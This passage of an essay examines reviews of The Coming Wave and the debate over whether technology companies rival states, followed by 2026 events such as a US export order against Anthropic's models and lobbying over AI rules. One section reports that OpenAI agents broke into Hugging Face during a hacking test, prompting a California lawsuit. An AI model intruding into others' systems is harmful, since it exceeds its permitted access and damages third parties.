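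Both forecasts would be wrong if democratic states used AI to provide better services, kept the companies under control and gave their citizens little reason to leave. Suleyman and Bhaskar do not predict this outcome in the chapter, because they expect governments to grow stronger mainly through surveillance. But they hope for this outcome because they see it as the best chance of containment.

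## What reviewers said, and whether governments still have the upper hand

Reviewers of *The Coming Wave* wrote mostly about the promise and dangers of AI and synthetic biology, and about whether anyone could contain these technologies. They paid little attention to the book's forecast that companies will grow into state-like powers, although writers on international politics had been debating a similar claim since 2021.

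### Reception

*The Coming Wave* was widely reviewed in newspapers and shortlisted for the *Financial Times* Business Book of the Year in 2023, according to Winter's (2024) review for law librarians. Its website quotes praise from Bill Gates, Yuval Noah Harari and about thirty other public figures, including Reid Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection with Suleyman.

Shapiro (2023), a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, was less impressed. In *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*, Shapiro wrote in the *Guardian* that Suleyman was at his most compelling on the promise and danger of the new technologies, but that his remedies were "not reassuring".

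Shapiro and Winter don't discuss the book's forecast that technology companies will grow into state-like powers. Neither do the reviews in *Joint Force Quarterly* and *Issues in Science and Technology*, or the one from the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns on genetic technology. Worley gives the forecast one sentence. Most of these reviewers' criticisms are still relevant to corporate power, because they concern who could restrain the companies.

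### Criticisms and the book's replies

Worley finds it plausible that companies could gain the kind of power the East India Company had. But he objects that Suleyman describes worst cases and leaves out the possibility that people will adapt to the technologies step by step, which could produce a different outcome. Shapiro gives an example of such adaptation. In 2018 a scientist in China announced that he had altered the DNA of two baby girls. A court sent him to prison for three years, and Shapiro knew of no similar case since. Shapiro also thought AI research might stall, as it had before, and give societies more time, but it has sped up instead.

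Suleyman and Bhaskar can reply that adaptation takes time and that AI develops too quickly to allow much of it. For this reason they want to slow the wave, perhaps with export controls, and they write that "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable". The history of the East India Company supports both sides, because Parliament did adapt to the company but took most of a century to do it.

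Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), who both work for the US Army, ask why Suleyman relies on the nation-state to achieve ends "so clearly counter to state power". They argue that if almost anyone can eventually use an American or Chinese advance, no state can contain it alone. Containment would have to be international, and states would have to give up some sovereignty to make it work.

The book calls for treaties, which need governments strong enough to sign them and enforce them on companies at home. But it also forecasts that states will weaken, so treaties can work only if governments act before that happens.

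Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI’s Wave* (2024), find many of the book's proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". Suleyman wants an Apollo programme for AI safety. Mitcham and Fuchs borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. They think AI safety resembles the second problem, which more money and engineers cannot solve by themselves. They also doubt that any country or international body could detect and stop a dangerous project. Suleyman and Bhaskar partly agree. They admit that the "we" people call on to control technology does not yet exist, and they propose a popular movement to create it.

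Suleyman also suggests that AI companies spend 20 percent of their research budgets on safety. Shapiro asks why a company in a hurry to sell its products would do so, and this objection is harder to answer. A company that did this alone would risk falling behind its rivals. A government could remove that risk by requiring every company to comply, but the proposal would then depend on the government's power over the companies.

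The Center for Genetics and Society's *AI, Biotech, and the Race to Control the Future* also criticizes Suleyman himself. It puts his fortune at roughly half a billion dollars and calls the book's discussion of politics "wholly inadequate". Suleyman and Bhaskar do write that "profit drives the coming wave" and that no route to safety can ignore this, and they call it unsustainable that private salaries can be ten times public ones. The Center answers that the gap is far wider, since no public servant could legally earn even 1 percent of Suleyman's fortune in a career. The pay gap matters because a government that cannot hire experts has to rely on the companies' experts to tell it what needs regulating.

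Suleyman's best defence is that he has tried to restrain a company from inside. At Google he worked on new forms of governance, including an external council on AI ethics. More than 2,500 employees signed a petition against one of its members, the president of a conservative think tank, and Google cancelled the council nine days after announcing it. Because the employees' protest ended the council, the case is weak evidence about the influence of profit, but it illustrates how easily a company can drop a restraint it has placed on itself.

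### Do technology companies rival states?

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political consultancy Eurasia Group, began the wider dispute in October 2021 with "The Technopolar Moment", an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Axios' *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021) highlighted his central claim, that people should start thinking of the biggest technology companies as "similar to states".

Bremmer, in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, bases the claim on control of digital space. Companies built that space, write its rules and decide what people see there. His main example is what companies did after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used, though no government had told them to. Bremmer thinks this sets technology companies apart even from the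 East India Company, which operated in physical space and through governments.

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied in *Foreign Policy* the next month. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021) carries extracts from his reply. Walt points out that the number of independent states has grown steadily since 1945, because peoples without a state want one. In an emergency, people turn to their government, not to the head of Apple. Companies also owe their privileges to governments, including limited liability and, in the United States, legal protection for websites that host other people's posts. A government also cut off the Chinese company Huawei from chips it needed by blocking the sales. Clifford, in *TiB 195*, cites Walt's summary that physical space is essential while digital space is optional.

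Bremmer and Walt disagree less than their titles suggest. Bremmer accepts that governments have ways to rein companies in, because servers, money and employees are all in some state's territory, but he doubts that all governments are able and willing to do so. He is describing influence, though he calls it sovereignty. Walt is writing about final authority, and he is right that states hold it, since Facebook could close a president's account but could not remove him from office.

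The influence may not last, either. Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, wrote *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing* soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. He noted that Musk had needed Saudi money for the purchase and had to avoid angering several governments at once, and concluded that people should never underestimate how much capital depends on the state. Trump's return to office supports that conclusion. Four years after Facebook banned Trump, its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, attended Trump's second inauguration.

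### Capturing the state from inside

Bremmer (2025) has since revised his forecast. *The Technopolar Paradox* describes a world divided between China, where the Communist Party has firmly controlled technology companies since it cracked down on Alibaba's Jack Ma in 2020, and the United States, where a few technology owners increasingly shape national policy. Bremmer argues that some of these owners, who once hoped to make the state obsolete, now want to capture it, partly because AI and space technology need state support to grow.

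Bremmer's chief example is again Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024. Trump then put Musk in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which dismissed tens of thousands of civil servants and gained access to confidential government data. Bremmer fears that DOGE weakened federal agencies so badly that private companies may become essential to fill the gap. Companies would then take over some of the state's work, as Suleyman and Bhaskar predict, but they would do so because a company owner had helped dismantle the state's capacity.

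*Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a set of essays by scholars of politics, compares this kind of capture with attempts to escape the state altogether. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting a technology company with at least 78 square miles of land and $1 billion to invest impose taxes and set up its own courts and school districts. This would have come closer to a company-state than anything Samsung has done. The public objected at once, and the governor soon backed down.

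Alina Utrata, in the same collection, argues that control of computer systems gives companies a newer kind of power. A lobbyist has to persuade an official, but a company that runs a government's computers can switch them off. Amazon said in 2020 that its cloud service, which rents out computing over the internet, had more than 6,000 government agencies as customers. A company that used this power against its home government would face courts and police, but a foreign government would have fewer ways to respond.

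Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, also in the collection, see governments drawing the companies into their own plans. Apple tried to stay out of the rivalry between the United States and China by moving some production to India and Vietnam, and the Trump administration reprimanded it for not moving the work to America. Musk's position also proved fragile. His time at DOGE was brief, and he fell out with Trump. Capture gave him more direct power over government than any market share could have, but only while the president allowed it.

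### Suleyman's plan for corporate power

In *The AI Power Paradox*, an essay published just before the book, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argue that governments "neither understand nor control AI", so rules made without the companies would fail. They want AI companies to attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI. The companies would not have the rights of states, and states would keep a final veto. Governments would also have to guard against regulatory capture, in which companies use political influence to bend the rules in their favour.

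Bremmer and Suleyman's essay proposes three kinds of institution. A scientific body, like the UN's climate panel, would assess the technology. The United States and China would agree on limits, with a third party to check chips and data centres. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the body that coordinates the world's financial regulators, would respond to crises and could order the removal of an extremely dangerous open model from the internet. They also want developers to prove that a system is safe above a reasonable threshold, so that governments would not have to prove it dangerous.

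The example of banking gives the plan some support, since regulators deal constantly with the largest banks and still give them orders. But regulators can read a bank's accounts, whereas Bremmer and Suleyman say that AI companies alone understand most of what they are building. A company with that advantage could shape an agreement it helps write, and a warning against capture does not prevent this. Suleyman was also running an AI company at the time, so the role he proposed for such companies would include his own.

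Bremmer and Suleyman predicted that a handful of businesses would largely determine AI's course for at least the next few years, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did, and events in 2026 tested that prediction.

### The order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing national security concerns. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

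A government used its sovereign power to order one of the world's leading AI companies to stop offering its best products, and the company obeyed. Earlier that month, an executive order had asked companies to give the government access to new models before release but expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *Lawfare*, an American legal publication, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The prediction that companies would set AI's course whatever Washington did had failed in less than three years.

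The order also met the book's definition of containment, though for only 19 days, because it shut down a technology already in use. It worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. A similar order would not have worked on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, and the US government cannot command Chinese developers. GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* reports Bremmer's view that regulation by one country will not work, because start-ups already use cheap Chinese models widely.

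Other governments had no such power over Anthropic. A European ministry that relied on one of the two models could neither prevent nor lift the order. A country in that position depends on both an American AI company and the American government, so the two can be hard to tell apart.

How the department used its power should also worry anyone who shares the book's hopes for the state. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the restrictions began after the Pentagon flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and that nobody had told the company why. The grand bargain depends on checks, and a court or legislature cannot easily check an order whose reasons are secret.

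### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. California sued OpenAI in state court on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

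A court has yet to decide whether that is true, but OpenAI has to answer the suit whatever its size, and the court can enforce a judgment against it. An AI company can take California to court only if the law lets it sue the state. However, California filed the suit four months after the break-in, and a judgment may take years, during which OpenAI can release many new models. Containment is mainly about preventing harm, and courts are better at making a company pay for harm than at preventing it.

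### Companies as authors of the rules

AI companies have more success shaping rules before they become law. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

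The bill would have placed the burden of proof on the government, whereas Bremmer and Suleyman wanted it placed on the developer. It would also have made an order like the one in June much harder to issue. Anthropic was proposing legal limits on state power soon after being subject to it. Companies have always lobbied, and only Congress can turn a draft into law. The limits could protect the public from arbitrary orders as well as protect Anthropic from regulation, so it is hard to tell from the text alone whether the bill was an attempt at capture.

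OpenAI went further towards making rules without a legislature. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed that AI developers agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested using how well a model predicts text as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Four days after the proposal, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers could easily game the measure.

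If the developers did agree, private companies would be deciding how quickly a technology that affects everyone should advance. That would fit Suleyman and Bhaskar's forecast better than the lobbying over Anthropic's bill does. But each developer would gain by breaking the agreement while its rivals kept to it, and OpenAI has no means of punishing one that did. It would need a law or a contract that a court would uphold, whereas the East India Company could enforce its rules with soldiers.
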